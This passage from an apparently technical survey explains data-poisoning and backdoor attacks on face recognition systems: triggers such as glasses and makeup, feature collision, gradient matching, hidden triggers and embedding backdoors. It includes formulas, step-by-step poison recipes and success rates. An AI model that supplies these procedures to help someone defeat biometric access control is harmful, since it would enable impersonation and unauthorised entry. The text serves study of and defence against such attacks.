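Large numbers of repetitions do not by themselves explain why the network learns to recognise the glasses instead of memorising 57 faces. For that, consider the last layer of the classifier, where the score of the target $t$ is $W_t^\top x$. Each training step on a poisoned image $i$ changes the target's weight vector by

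$$\Delta W_t=\eta\,(1-p_t)\,x_i,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the network currently gives the target and $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the features of a poisoned image are roughly the sum of two parts, $x_i=f_i+g$. The part $g$ comes from the glasses and is the same every time, while $f_i$ describes how this face differs from the average one. Early in training $p_t$ is close to zero for all 57 images, so together they change $W_t$ by about

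$$\eta\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{57} f_i+57g\Big).$$

The facial features $f_i$ come from different people and point in different directions, so they partly cancel when added. If the directions were random, their sum would be only about $\sqrt{57}\approx 7.5$ times as long as a single $f_i$, while the glasses add up to the full $57g$. The glasses therefore predict the target's name much more reliably than any facial feature. Training on hundreds of correctly labelled photographs of other people also lowers the target's score on their faces, but it hardly weakens the link between the glasses and the target's name unless other people in the training set wear something similar.

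The calculation also fits the success of faint training patterns. If $W_t$ contains a large multiple of $g$, a stronger pattern in the test image gives a higher score. Chen and colleagues found that success rose with the blend ratio of the test image, and that the network always identified the pattern alone, without a face, as the target.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second network, VGG-Face, in a setup even closer to the situation in the formula. They kept the first 37 of its 38 layers as other researchers had trained them on clean faces, so the poison could change only the last layer. Some triggers became much harder to plant. The faint purple sunglasses now needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 95.12%, about two and a half times the average number of genuine images per person. The random noise pattern became easier to plant, reaching 99.86% with just 11 images. This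 is probably because the frozen layers already turned the noise into features unlike those of any face, but responded only weakly to the faint sunglasses.

The network can learn to treat the glasses as a trigger with little loss of accuracy on ordinary faces, because it has spare capacity. Gu and colleagues describe an ideal backdoor as two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger and overrides the first. An attacker usually can't add a second network, because the customer chooses the design, but ordinary training on poisoned data can produce weights that do both jobs within one network. DeepID fitted 99.94% of its clean training images, so there is no reason to expect that learning one more pattern would make it less accurate on ordinary faces.

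### Other objects on the face

Chen and colleagues pasted most of their glasses on digitally. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested real objects more thoroughly. They collected 3,205 images of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven cheap objects. They trained three existing network designs on a large face dataset, then retrained the last two layers of each to recognise the volunteers. They ran the attack with each object, making each volunteer the target in turn. The first three columns of figures give average success rates when 25% of the training images were poisoned.

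| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet | VGG16 with 75 people, 10 under the attacker's control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 85% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% | 68% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% | not reported |

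The last column comes from a harder test, which simulates a dishonest worker who supplies only part of a dataset. The researchers added their ten volunteers to a set of 65 public figures and chose one of those figures as the target. The attacker poisoned a quarter of the images they supplied. In another test with up to 500 people, sunglasses and bandanas still worked as triggers more than 95% of the time.

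The poison rates of 15% to 25% in Wenger and colleagues' study are far higher than the 0.01% of Chen and colleagues, mostly because the dataset was much smaller. Wenger and colleagues trained on about 430 clean images in all, so a 15% rate took about 76 poisoned images and a 25% rate about 143. Those counts are similar to the 57 to 230 that worked with solid glasses on the larger dataset. However, the target had only about 43 genuine images, so the poisoned images outnumbered them by two or three to one.

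Earrings were the one trigger that clearly failed, because of their position rather than their size. Tattoos about as small worked well. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, the attack's success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck lowered it from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana there lowered it from 98% to 72%. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the answer showed that the networks relied mainly on the face and made little use of anything beside it.

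The apparent exception, 85% for earrings on DenseNet, came with a drop in clean accuracy to 63%. According to the researchers, the network could not use the earrings, so it linked the target's name to facial features that happened to occur in the poisoned photographs. It then gave that name to many people who were not wearing earrings. An operator would reject a model this inaccurate after the first test.

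Another weakness of everyday objects as triggers is that other people own similar ones. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, including hats, scarves and masks, and more than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. But only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever set off the sunglasses backdoor, because three of the volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, which had taught the network that glasses alone do not identify the target. When the researchers removed those three people and trained again, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time. This probably also explains why the wrong glasses never worked in Chen and colleagues' experiment, whose 1,283 people must have included many who wore glasses. An attacker can deliberately make a backdoor more selective by adding correctly labelled photographs of people wearing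 similar objects. Adding photographs with five other bandanas greatly reduced accidental activations but did not eliminate them.

The attacks survived fairly realistic conditions. Blurring, compression and camera noise barely weakened the sunglasses and bandana triggers, even when they noticeably lowered accuracy on faces without a trigger. The bandana also worked on 95% of faces cropped from phone videos that the researchers filmed in a new place. An attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone, either. Wenger and colleagues poisoned the training data with ordinary photographs that had sunglasses or bandanas pasted on, and real sunglasses and bandanas then set off the backdoor about as well as pasted ones. Chen and colleagues, however, had needed to include photographs of people actually wearing the glasses, perhaps because their pasted glasses were faint.

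### Makeup and facial expressions

Bright stickers and identical sunglasses are easy to spot if anyone looks through the target's folder. Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *MakeupAttack*, used makeup instead. They trained a second network, the generator, to copy the makeup from a reference photograph onto any face while keeping the person recognisable. The attack then works as follows:

1. The generator adds makeup to a share of the training photographs, choosing the most suitable of several reference styles for each face.
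2. The attacker files these photographs under the target's name.
3. While the victim's network trains, the attacker queries it and adjusts the generator so that the network's features for the made-up faces move closer to those for the target's genuine photographs.
4. The attacker replaces the poisoned photographs with new ones from the improved generator, and training continues.

Sun and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images in two datasets. The attack succeeded 96.03% of the time on average with 62 people from PubFig, and 99.83% with 270 people from VGGFace2. The poisoned models' accuracy on clean images stayed within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned models' average.

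The paper calls this a black-box attack, although it involves replacing training images while the victim's model is training, which few attackers could do. That step hardly matters, because success rates were still 95.41% and 99.67% with a fixed set of poisoned photographs. The poison rate is a bigger obstacle. Everyone in the PubFig set had 72 images, so poisoning 10% of the whole set puts roughly six times as many photographs of strangers wearing makeup in the target's folder as genuine photographs. In the VGGFace2 set the ratio is about 27 to one. The makeup may look natural, but people in these datasets have such similar numbers of photographs that counting those under each name would reveal the attack. The generator also added the makeup in the test images digitally, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person could apply it by hand accurately enough.

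*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a version that would suit an insider. The attacker adds makeup only to his own photographs and labels them with the name of someone with more access. The system recognises him when he isn't wearing the makeup, so he can use the building normally, but identifies him as the other person when he is.

Facial expressions would be even less conspicuous triggers, but there is little evidence that they work. Sun and colleagues describe FaceHack, a 2021 attack that used photo filters to change people's expressions, features or apparent age. They say it did not achieve significant success, though they were presenting a rival method and left FaceHack out of their own comparison. It may be weak because most people smile in some of their photographs, so a smile appears under hundreds of correct names, and those photographs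 would keep the network from connecting it with one person. An attacker would need an expression that hardly anyone else in the training set makes. Sun and colleagues also mention an earlier attack that used specially designed marks on eyebrows and beards, which are rarer than smiles and so should be easier for a network to learn.

### Errors for a whole group, without a trigger

An attacker may also want the system to fail for a group of people who wear nothing unusual. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, choose the group with a filter $\mathcal{F}$, which gives 1 for images of people in the group and 0 for everyone else. They measure the attack by how much it raises the error rate inside the group:

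$$\text{target damage}=\Pr\big[\hat y_{\text{poisoned}}\neq y\mid\mathcal{F}(x)=1\big]-\Pr\big[\hat y_{\text{clean}}\neq y\mid\mathcal{F}(x)=1\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and $\hat y$ is the answer of a model trained with or without the poison. The same difference for people outside the group, where $\mathcal{F}(x)=0$, is the collateral damage, which the attacker wants to keep near zero. If the filter selects one person's photograph, the attack is an ordinary targeted one, and if the filter selects everyone, the attack is general degradation. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later study of these attacks, points out that the attacker does not need to know in advance which images the system will get wrong. The errors should extend to new photographs of anyone in the group.

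The attacker needs a separate collection of similar photographs, and either annotations such as age and race or a program that groups similar faces. The attacker picks a group, takes photographs of its members from this collection, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set.

Jagielski and colleagues tested this on UTKFace, a set of face photographs annotated with age, race and gender. They trained models on 7,000 of the images to classify gender. In their strongest result, 29 poisoned images raised the error in one group by 50%. Most groups were much harder to attack. In one set of tests, they retrained only the last layer of a network and added as many mislabelled images as the targeted group already had. The error rate rose by 40 percentage points in the worst-affected group, but by an average of only 8.6 points across the ten worst. Adding twice as many brought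 that average to 14.4 points. Wrong labels then outnumbered correct ones in the group two to one, but the network apparently couldn't separate most of these groups from the rest of the population, so correct labels on similar-looking people outside the group counteracted the poison.

The experiment did not involve identifying anyone. In a recogniser, each member of the group has a different correct name, so an attacker who filed all their photographs under one wrong name would have to overcome each person's own photographs separately. By the arithmetic for Alice and Bob, relabelling a modest share of each person's photographs at random might make the system reject those people, but Jagielski and colleagues did not test this. If it worked, the operator could easily mistake the result for ordinary bias, since face recognition systems already often make more errors on some groups than on others.

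## Correctly labelled images that still mislead the model

Mislabelled poison is vulnerable to detection because it puts other people's faces in the target's folder. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found some of it with a simple check. They hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000, trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, and inspected the roughly 300 images whose labels it gave the lowest probability. About 20 of those were poisoned. To get past such a check, an attacker can use photographs that do show the person named and hide the poison in small changes to the pixels.

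### Feature collision

Suppose an attacker wants the system to take one particular photograph of Alice for Bob. The attacker alters a photograph of Bob very slightly and gets it into the training set under Bob's name. It still looks like Bob, but the network computes almost the same features for it as for Alice's photograph. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, call this a feature collision and find the altered image $p$ by solving

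$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2.$$

Here $b$ is the base image, Bob's original photograph, and $t$ is the target image, the photograph of Alice, although the target identity is still Bob. The function $f$ gives the features that the network computes just before its last layer. The first term pulls the features towards Alice's, the second penalises visible changes to Bob's photograph, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

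Both terms can be small because some pixel changes affect a network's features much more than others. For example, a network might compute one feature, $f(x)=x_1+10x_2$, from a two-pixel image. The base image $(0,0)$ has feature value 0, and the target image $(5,0)$ has feature value 5. The two images are 5 apart, but the attacker can match the target's feature value exactly by raising the base image's second pixel by only 0.5, because $10\times0.5=5$. The resulting image, $(0,\,0.5)$, still looks like the base image. Solving the full objective with $\beta=1$ gives a change of 0.49 and a feature value of 4.95. With $\beta=100$, the change shrinks to 0.25, but the feature value reaches only about half the target's.

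Suppose the victim downloads this network, keeps $f$ frozen and trains only the last layer. Without the poisoned image, the last layer might put the boundary between Bob and Alice at 2.5. The poisoned image has a feature value of 5 and is labelled Bob, so training moves the boundary past 5, and Alice's photograph ends up on Bob's side. With only one feature, many of Alice's other photographs would end up there too, but with thousands of features, training can tilt the boundary so that one photograph changes sides and nearly all the others stay where they were.

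Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a frozen network, InceptionV3, and 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They ran the attack on each of 1,099 test photographs, adding one poisoned image each time, and every attack succeeded. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, but accuracy on the test photographs fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. The conditions suited the attacker, who knew the exact network. The last layer also had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every label, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible.

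### Why retraining the whole network weakens the collision

A victim who retrains every layer also changes $f$. In the two-pixel example, training could reduce the weight of 10 on the second pixel to zero. The poisoned image would then have a feature value of 0, like Bob's other photographs, and Alice's would stay at 5. The network would fit the poisoned image's label without misidentifying Alice.

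Shafahi and colleagues saw the same thing in a small network that classifies images from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes such as frogs and airplanes. Retraining changed the early layers but hardly moved the boundary between classes, and the network again placed the poisoned frog image among the other frogs.

To stop the network separating the two images, they blended a faint copy of the target image into each base image at 30% opacity before optimising it. In the two-pixel example, this moves the base image to $(1.5,\,0)$, so it shares a feature with the target that the network can't ignore and still recognise the target's class. They also made 50 poisoned images, each from a different base image. With both measures, a chosen bird passed as a dog about 60% of the time. Airplanes passed as frogs 53% of the time when chosen at random, and 70% when the attacker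 chose those the network was least confident about.

The blending may make the label look wrong. According to Shafahi and colleagues, a 30% overlay is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 images, but those are only 32 pixels wide, and a second face would probably be easier to see in a 112-pixel face crop. They also suggest hiding the target person in a group photograph. A face recogniser would crop each face separately, so this would either fail or produce ordinary mislabelled images.

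### Surrounding the target image

Feature collision can also fail if the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. A poisoned image that matches Alice's photograph in one network's feature space may be some distance from it in another's, so the decision boundary could pass between them. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore place several poisoned images around the target image in feature space.

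Suppose the network has two features and Alice's photograph lies at $(5,0)$. The attacker places poisoned images of Bob at $(5,3)$ and $(5,-3)$. Any straight boundary with both of them on Bob's side also has their midpoint, Alice's photograph, on that side. The same is true of every weighted average of the poisoned images' features, as long as the weights are not negative and add up to 1. These averages form a shape called a convex polytope. The attacker tries to get the target image into it, or close to it, in $m$ substitute networks at once:

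$$\min_{\{p_j\},\{c_{ij}\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c_{ij}\ge0,\quad \sum_{j}c_{ij}=1,\quad \|p_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The $k$ poisoned images are $p_1,\dots,p_k$, made from base images $b_1,\dots,b_k$. The weights $c_{ij}$ can differ from one substitute network to the next, so the target image doesn't need to be at the same place in each polytope. Under the last condition, no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$.

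In their main test, Zhu and colleagues put five poisoned ships among 500 CIFAR-10 images, a poison rate of 1%, and tried to make a chosen frog pass as a ship. The victims kept their features frozen. Feature collision succeeded no more than half the time against each of eight network designs, while the polytope attack reached or came close to 50% against most of them. When the victims retrained every layer, the attack almost always failed. Applying the objective at several depths of the network raised success above 60% for designs that the attacker had used as substitutes, but the attack still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, which the attacker had not used. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports success rates about 50% higher against some victims for a variant that aims for the middle of the polytope.

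### Gradient matching

If the victim trains a model from random weights, the attacker has no fixed features to target. *MetaPoison* (2020) claims the first correctly labelled attack that works in this setting. The attack simulates a few steps of the victim's training each time it adjusts the poison. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, and proposes a method that needs much less.

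They start from what a mislabelled image would do. If Alice's photograph $x^t$ were in the training set under Bob's name, $y^{adv}$, it would change the network's weights $\theta$ in a direction given by the gradient of its loss, $g_t$. Training uses the images only through such gradients. If altered photographs of Bob produce a gradient in the same direction, they should have a similar effect. The attacker therefore minimises

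$$\mathcal{B}=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},$$

$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{adv}\big),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. $F$ is the network, $\mathcal{L}$ its loss, and $\Delta_i$ the change to the $i$th of $P$ poisoned images, whose label $y_i$ is correct. Only the sum of the poisoned images' gradients has to match the target gradient in direction. For example, two poisoned images with gradients $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$ together match a target gradient of $(3,4)$, though neither matches it alone. No single poisoned image needs to resemble Alice's photograph, even in its features.

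The attacker makes the poison as follows:

1. Take a network trained on clean data, keep its weights fixed, and choose $P$ training images that really show Bob.
2. Add a small random change to each image, within $\pm\varepsilon$ per colour value.
3. Shift, crop or flip the altered images at random, as the victim probably will during training.
4. Calculate $\mathcal{B}$ and adjust the pixels slightly to lower it, cutting off any change larger than $\varepsilon$.
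5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds.
6. Start again from step 2 with new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the set with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

On CIFAR-10, the random shifts in step 3 raised the attack's success rate from 32.5% to 91.25% when the victim also used random shifts in training.

If $g$ is the gradient of the victim's whole training loss and $g_t$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss (the loss on Alice's photograph under Bob's name), a training step of size $\alpha$ changes the attacker's loss by about $-\alpha\,\langle g_t,g\rangle$. Ordinary training therefore lowers the attacker's loss whenever the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart and the step is small enough. Geiping and colleagues prove that if this alignment lasts throughout training, the network settles at weights where, to a first approximation, no small change would lower the attacker's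 loss further. That's a strong assumption, because the attacker matches the gradients at only one set of weights. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, though, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and turned negative on clean data.

Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, changing pixel values by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. Their attack worked 90% of the time on ResNet-18, a common network design, trained from scratch. In the same test, feature collision worked 1.25% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%. On ImageNet, the attack worked 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned and changes of up to 8, and making the poison took under four hours on one graphics processor. The researchers also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet, with changes of up to 32, to Google's Cloud AutoML without knowing anything about its network. The attacker's label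 was the top answer in one of five runs and among the top five answers in all of them.

As with the 57 pairs of glasses, the poison rate makes the attack look smaller than it is. The poisoned images are only 0.05% of ImageNet, but they all belong to one of its 1,000 categories, so they amount to about half of an average category. Half of an average person's folder in the face dataset MS1MV2 would be about 34 photographs. The ImageNet result doesn't show whether so few would be enough to mislead a model.

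### Backdoors with the right name

A backdoor made with correctly labelled images would let the attacker fool the system with many different photographs, but just pasting the trigger onto Bob's own photographs hardly works. When Turner and colleagues tried the equivalent on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes, even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images.

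The attack fails because of the same last-layer training rule that made the strangers' glasses such an effective trigger. Each training step is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network already assigns to Bob. Once the network recognises Bob's face, $p$ is close to 1 and the step is close to zero, so the network learns almost nothing about the glasses he is wearing.

The attacker therefore has to make Bob's face hard for the network to recognise, while a person still sees Bob. Turner and colleagues use a separately trained classifier and look for the small change that most increases its loss on the correct label:

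$$x_{adv}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(x',y,\theta)$$

The attacker then adds the trigger. Because the image's other features now point to someone else, the trigger becomes the easiest way for the network to identify the image as Bob. In a test of this explanation, the network's loss on the poisoned images stayed high when the trigger was removed from them during training.

Blurring the image or adding noise doesn't work as well. A little random noise helped the attack, but a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that a network trained on featureless images learns to use the trigger only when there are no other features to use. At the door, the trigger has to override a clear view of another person's face, so the poisoned images also need to contain misleading features.

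With 75 poisoned images out of 50,000, this attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. An ordinary backdoor with mislabelled images was very effective with the same number. A fainter trigger required at least 300. The random crops and flips that most developers use in training made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but copying it into all four corners made it effective again. A pattern in the corners would be less useful against a face camera, for the same reason that earrings made a poor trigger.

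A checker might still notice that many of Bob's photographs share the same odd pattern. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, keep the trigger out of the training set altogether. They paste it onto a photograph $s$ of someone else to get $\tilde s$, and then alter Bob's photograph $b$ until its features match:

$$\min_{z}\ \|f(z)-f(\tilde s)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

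This is feature collision with a patched image, a photograph with the trigger pasted on it, as the target. To make the trigger work on new photographs, the attacker generates many poisoned images together. In each round, the attacker pastes the trigger at random places on a fresh sample of photographs, pairs each poisoned image with a patched one nearby in feature space, and alters the poisoned image to move it slightly closer to its pair. The victim doesn't see the trigger until the attacker uses it.

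Saha and colleagues added 100 such images to 800 genuine ones in the target category, then trained only the last layer of a network to separate two ImageNet categories. Adding a trigger that covered less than 2% of the picture reduced accuracy on new images from 98% to as little as 40%. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that this method fails when the victim trains a network from scratch. Its own attack replaces feature collision with gradient matching, selects which images to poison, and periodically retrains the substitute network while making the poison. It worked on networks trained from scratch, including on ImageNet.

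### The same attacks under common conditions

These success rates can't be compared directly because they come from different networks, datasets and limits on visible change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) approximately reproduced the original experiments for four attacks. They then ran six attacks under shared conditions on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and no colour value changed by more than 8. The first column below gives the reproduced results, and the others give those under shared conditions.

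| Attack | Original conditions | Frozen network, known to attacker | Frozen network, unknown | Trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not reproduced | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not reproduced | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Turner and colleagues' backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
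| Hidden trigger | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | under 3% |

The paper's appendix gives lower figures for several of the frozen-network tests, such as 16% instead of 22% for feature collision, so small differences in the table mean little. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the overall drop.

Changing a single condition often broke an attack. Feature collision fell from 92% to 4% when the victim used ResNet-18 instead of an older design, and from 92% to 7% with the limit of 8 on colour changes. The original method set no such limit, and one of its poisoned cat images was unrecognisable, so its label would not have looked right to a human checker. Turner and colleagues' backdoor fell from 86% to 1% when the victim used normal data augmentation. However, that reproduction put the trigger in only one corner, and Turner and colleagues designed their four-corner version to withstand augmentation.

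On the benchmark, gradient matching still worked in about a quarter of attempts against models trained from scratch, and Geiping and colleagues later reached 41% by preparing the poison on several network designs. More poison also helps. With 250 poisoned images in a training set of 2,500, feature collision prepared on several networks succeeded 69% of the time against networks the attacker didn't know. But those 250 images made up a whole class, and few attackers could replace all of someone's photographs. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the largest single source supplied only 5 to 14 of the first 100 results.

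*HalluProbe* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that process both images and text, describes backdoors that use correctly labelled images as generally weaker than those that use mislabelled ones, but harder to notice. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) counts correctly labelled attacks among the most troublesome threats because their labels look plausible and simple label checks miss them.

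### How far the results apply to faces

None of the success rates above come from face recognition. Shafahi and colleagues give an attack on face recognition as an example, but they tested their method on animals and airplanes. Two faces look much more alike than a dog and a fish, so an attacker might need smaller changes to the pixels. But face datasets contain few photographs per person, and the changes would have to survive cropping and alignment. Developers also discard an embedding network's last layer after training, so shifting a boundary in that layer would not be enough. Protective tools such as Fawkes rely on similar small changes.

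A live camera would be a further obstacle for attacks that aim at one photograph, as it would for Chen and colleagues' five noisy copies. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image after preparing the poison, the success rate fell from 92% to 7% for feature collision and from 88% to 40% for the convex polytope attack. A trigger that works on any photograph would in principle avoid this problem.

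## Backdoors in systems that compare faces by embedding

An embedding network's outputs for named people are removed before it is installed, but an attacker can still plant a backdoor in it by poisoning the training data alone. The backdoor makes people wearing the trigger match each other. In the version that has worked best, an insider must therefore enrol while wearing the trigger, so that anyone who wears it later matches the insider's record.

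### What remains without the last layer

Suppose an attacker labels photographs of strangers in purple sunglasses with Bob's name, and a developer trains an embedding network on them. If training on these photographs changed only the network's last layer, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with VGG-Face, the backdoor would disappear when the developer discarded that layer.

To survive, the backdoor has to be in the earlier layers. The margin loss moves each poisoned photograph's embedding towards Bob's centre, so the network may learn to place any face in those sunglasses near that direction. Suppose all such faces land within an angle $\varphi$ of it. Any two of them are then at most $2\varphi$ apart, so

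$$\cos(e_1,e_2)\ge\cos 2\varphi.$$

With $\varphi=25°$, the similarity is at least 0.64, which would pass a threshold of, say, 0.4. Two strangers in the same sunglasses would match each other, even if neither was in the training data. They would match an ordinary photograph only if its embedding lay near the same direction. Bob's probably does, but an office where Bob doesn't work may have no stored template near that direction.

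Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that closed-set attacks work in simple classification but perform poorly in open-set recognition. The classifiers they poisoned had learned only 5 to 100 people, and most were bad at comparing faces of people outside the training set, even without a trigger. One ArcFace network trained on 100 people wrongly rejected 59.1% of same-person comparisons at a threshold that accepted one in 1,000 different-person comparisons, an error rate too high for practical use. The result is good evidence that attacks on small classifiers don't transfer to open-set recognition, but weaker evidence about the effect of poisoning a network trained on tens of thousands of people.

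Voth and colleagues' own attack changes the training loss as well as the data. An earlier thesis on the method, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Dane, 2023), describes a loss in which one part preserves normal behaviour when the trigger is absent and the other produces the attacker's result when it is present. Dane reports that this is highly effective, but it requires control of the training code, which a dishonest labeller or the owner of an expired domain does not have. *FIDA*, the 2026 attack by a malicious supplier, also requires control of training, and its classifiers predicted race, emotion and age, not identity.

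### Who has to cooperate

An attacker who wants to impersonate someone in an embedding system can pursue one of three aims, which differ mostly in whose images must be in the training data and who must help at enrolment.

| Aim | Name in the literature | Who must be in the training data | Who must cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attacker with a trigger matches one victim | One-to-one | Both of them | Nobody else; the victim enrols normally |
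| Anyone with the trigger matches an insider | All-to-one | Neither of them | The insider, who enrols wearing the trigger |
| A face with the trigger matches many people | Master face | None of them | Nobody else; the victims enrol normally |

All three also require someone to get poisoned images into the training set, or to supply a network already trained on them. The one-to-one attack is useful against a firm that trains on photographs of its own staff, but much less useful against one that downloads a network trained on celebrities, unless the attacker can add photographs of the intended victim to that network's training set.

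### One attacker and one victim

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification*, illustrate the one-to-one attack with Bruce Lee as the impostor and Rowan Atkinson as the victim. The system accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are less than 0.25 apart. The distances in their example are:

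| Stored face | Atkinson | Lee | Lee with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atkinson | 0.12 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| Lee | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

Without the trigger, each man matches only himself. With it, Lee matches Atkinson and no longer matches his own stored face.

Unnervik and colleagues chose an impostor and a victim at random and poisoned the training data of FaceNet networks. A large checkerboard trigger succeeded 98.74% of the time on average. A small square averaged only 39.35%, with a standard deviation of about 43 percentage points, so some networks learned the backdoor well while others hardly learned it. Clean accuracy was about 84%, compared with about 86% for an unpoisoned network.

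The small trigger is difficult because the network must give very different embeddings to two almost identical pictures. It has to recognise the victim, recognise the impostor without the square, and move the impostor's embedding to the victim's when the square changes a few pixels. *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) studied the choice of people as another possible influence on success. Unnervik and colleagues also trained for longer with the small trigger, typically extending training from 100 epochs to as many as 500. They kept only the more successful networks for testing model pairing, a defence that compares the embeddings of two networks.

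### An insider who enrols wearing the trigger

In the all-to-one attack, nobody at the office needs to be in the training data:

1. The attacker puts a trigger on many training photographs and files them under one name.
2. A developer trains an embedding network on the poisoned dataset, and the office installs it.
3. An insider enrols while wearing the trigger, so the system stores a template in the part of the embedding space where triggered faces land.
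4. An accomplice arrives wearing the same trigger and claims to be the insider.

Unlike opening the door for an accomplice, the backdoor lets any number of accomplices in later, without the insider being there, and the access log shows the insider's name each time. But the insider may also need the trigger to get in, because their template is no longer close to the embedding of their ordinary face.

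Le Roux and colleagues tested whether data poisoning could produce this attack without any change to the training loss. They took five clean embedding networks of different designs, each trained on MS1MV2 with one of three margin losses, and trained them for 70 more epochs on poisoned data. Five percent of the images in that data contained a trigger and were labeled with the target's name. One trigger was a patch of random noise, 15 pixels square, in the corner of a 112-pixel face. The other was a pattern of wavy stripes blended over the whole face at 30%.

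The researchers then compared photographs of different people who all carried the same trigger. When the poisoned images were mislabelled, all or nearly all of these pairs matched on all five designs. Across the poisoning experiments for all aims, performance on ordinary faces stayed about the same except in two, where the network failed to learn its normal task. This is the strongest evidence so far that someone who controls only the training data can backdoor a modern embedding network.

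The attacks were much weaker when the poisoned images were correctly labelled. On MobileFaceNet, one of the five networks, the noise patch succeeded 0.1% to 3.5% of the time, depending on the test set, and the stripes 25% to 62%. This fits Turner and colleagues' finding that a network learns little about a trigger when it can already identify the person from their face.

An attacker may not need to poison the training data. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) presents FIBA, in which one person enrols wearing a calculated pattern, and anyone else wearing the pattern can then pass authentication. The paper evaluates FIBA on six face recognition models, five commercial authentication services and three internet-connected devices. Le Roux and colleagues tried a FIBA pattern on a clean MobileFaceNet, and 97.1% of the pairs that reached the matcher matched. When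 they used such a pattern as the trigger for a poisoned network, the figure was 97.9%, so poisoning added almost nothing in that case. Poisoning does let the attacker choose a smaller or more ordinary-looking object as the trigger.

### A face that matches many people

A master face would be more useful to an attacker, since it needs no insider. Le Roux and colleagues tried two ways to make one. They either put triggers on random images and shuffled the names, or left the names alone and added a term to the training loss:

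$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{face}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\|e_i^{\text{clean}}-e_j^{\text{pois}}\big\|_2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{face}}$ is the ordinary margin loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. This term is the average distance between $n$ clean embeddings and $m$ poisoned ones, so lowering it moves the embeddings of triggered faces closer to everyone else's. Only someone who controls the training procedure can add the term.

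Neither method worked well. In tests of the extractors alone, the attack's success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and the highest rates came from the networks that performed worst at their ordinary task.

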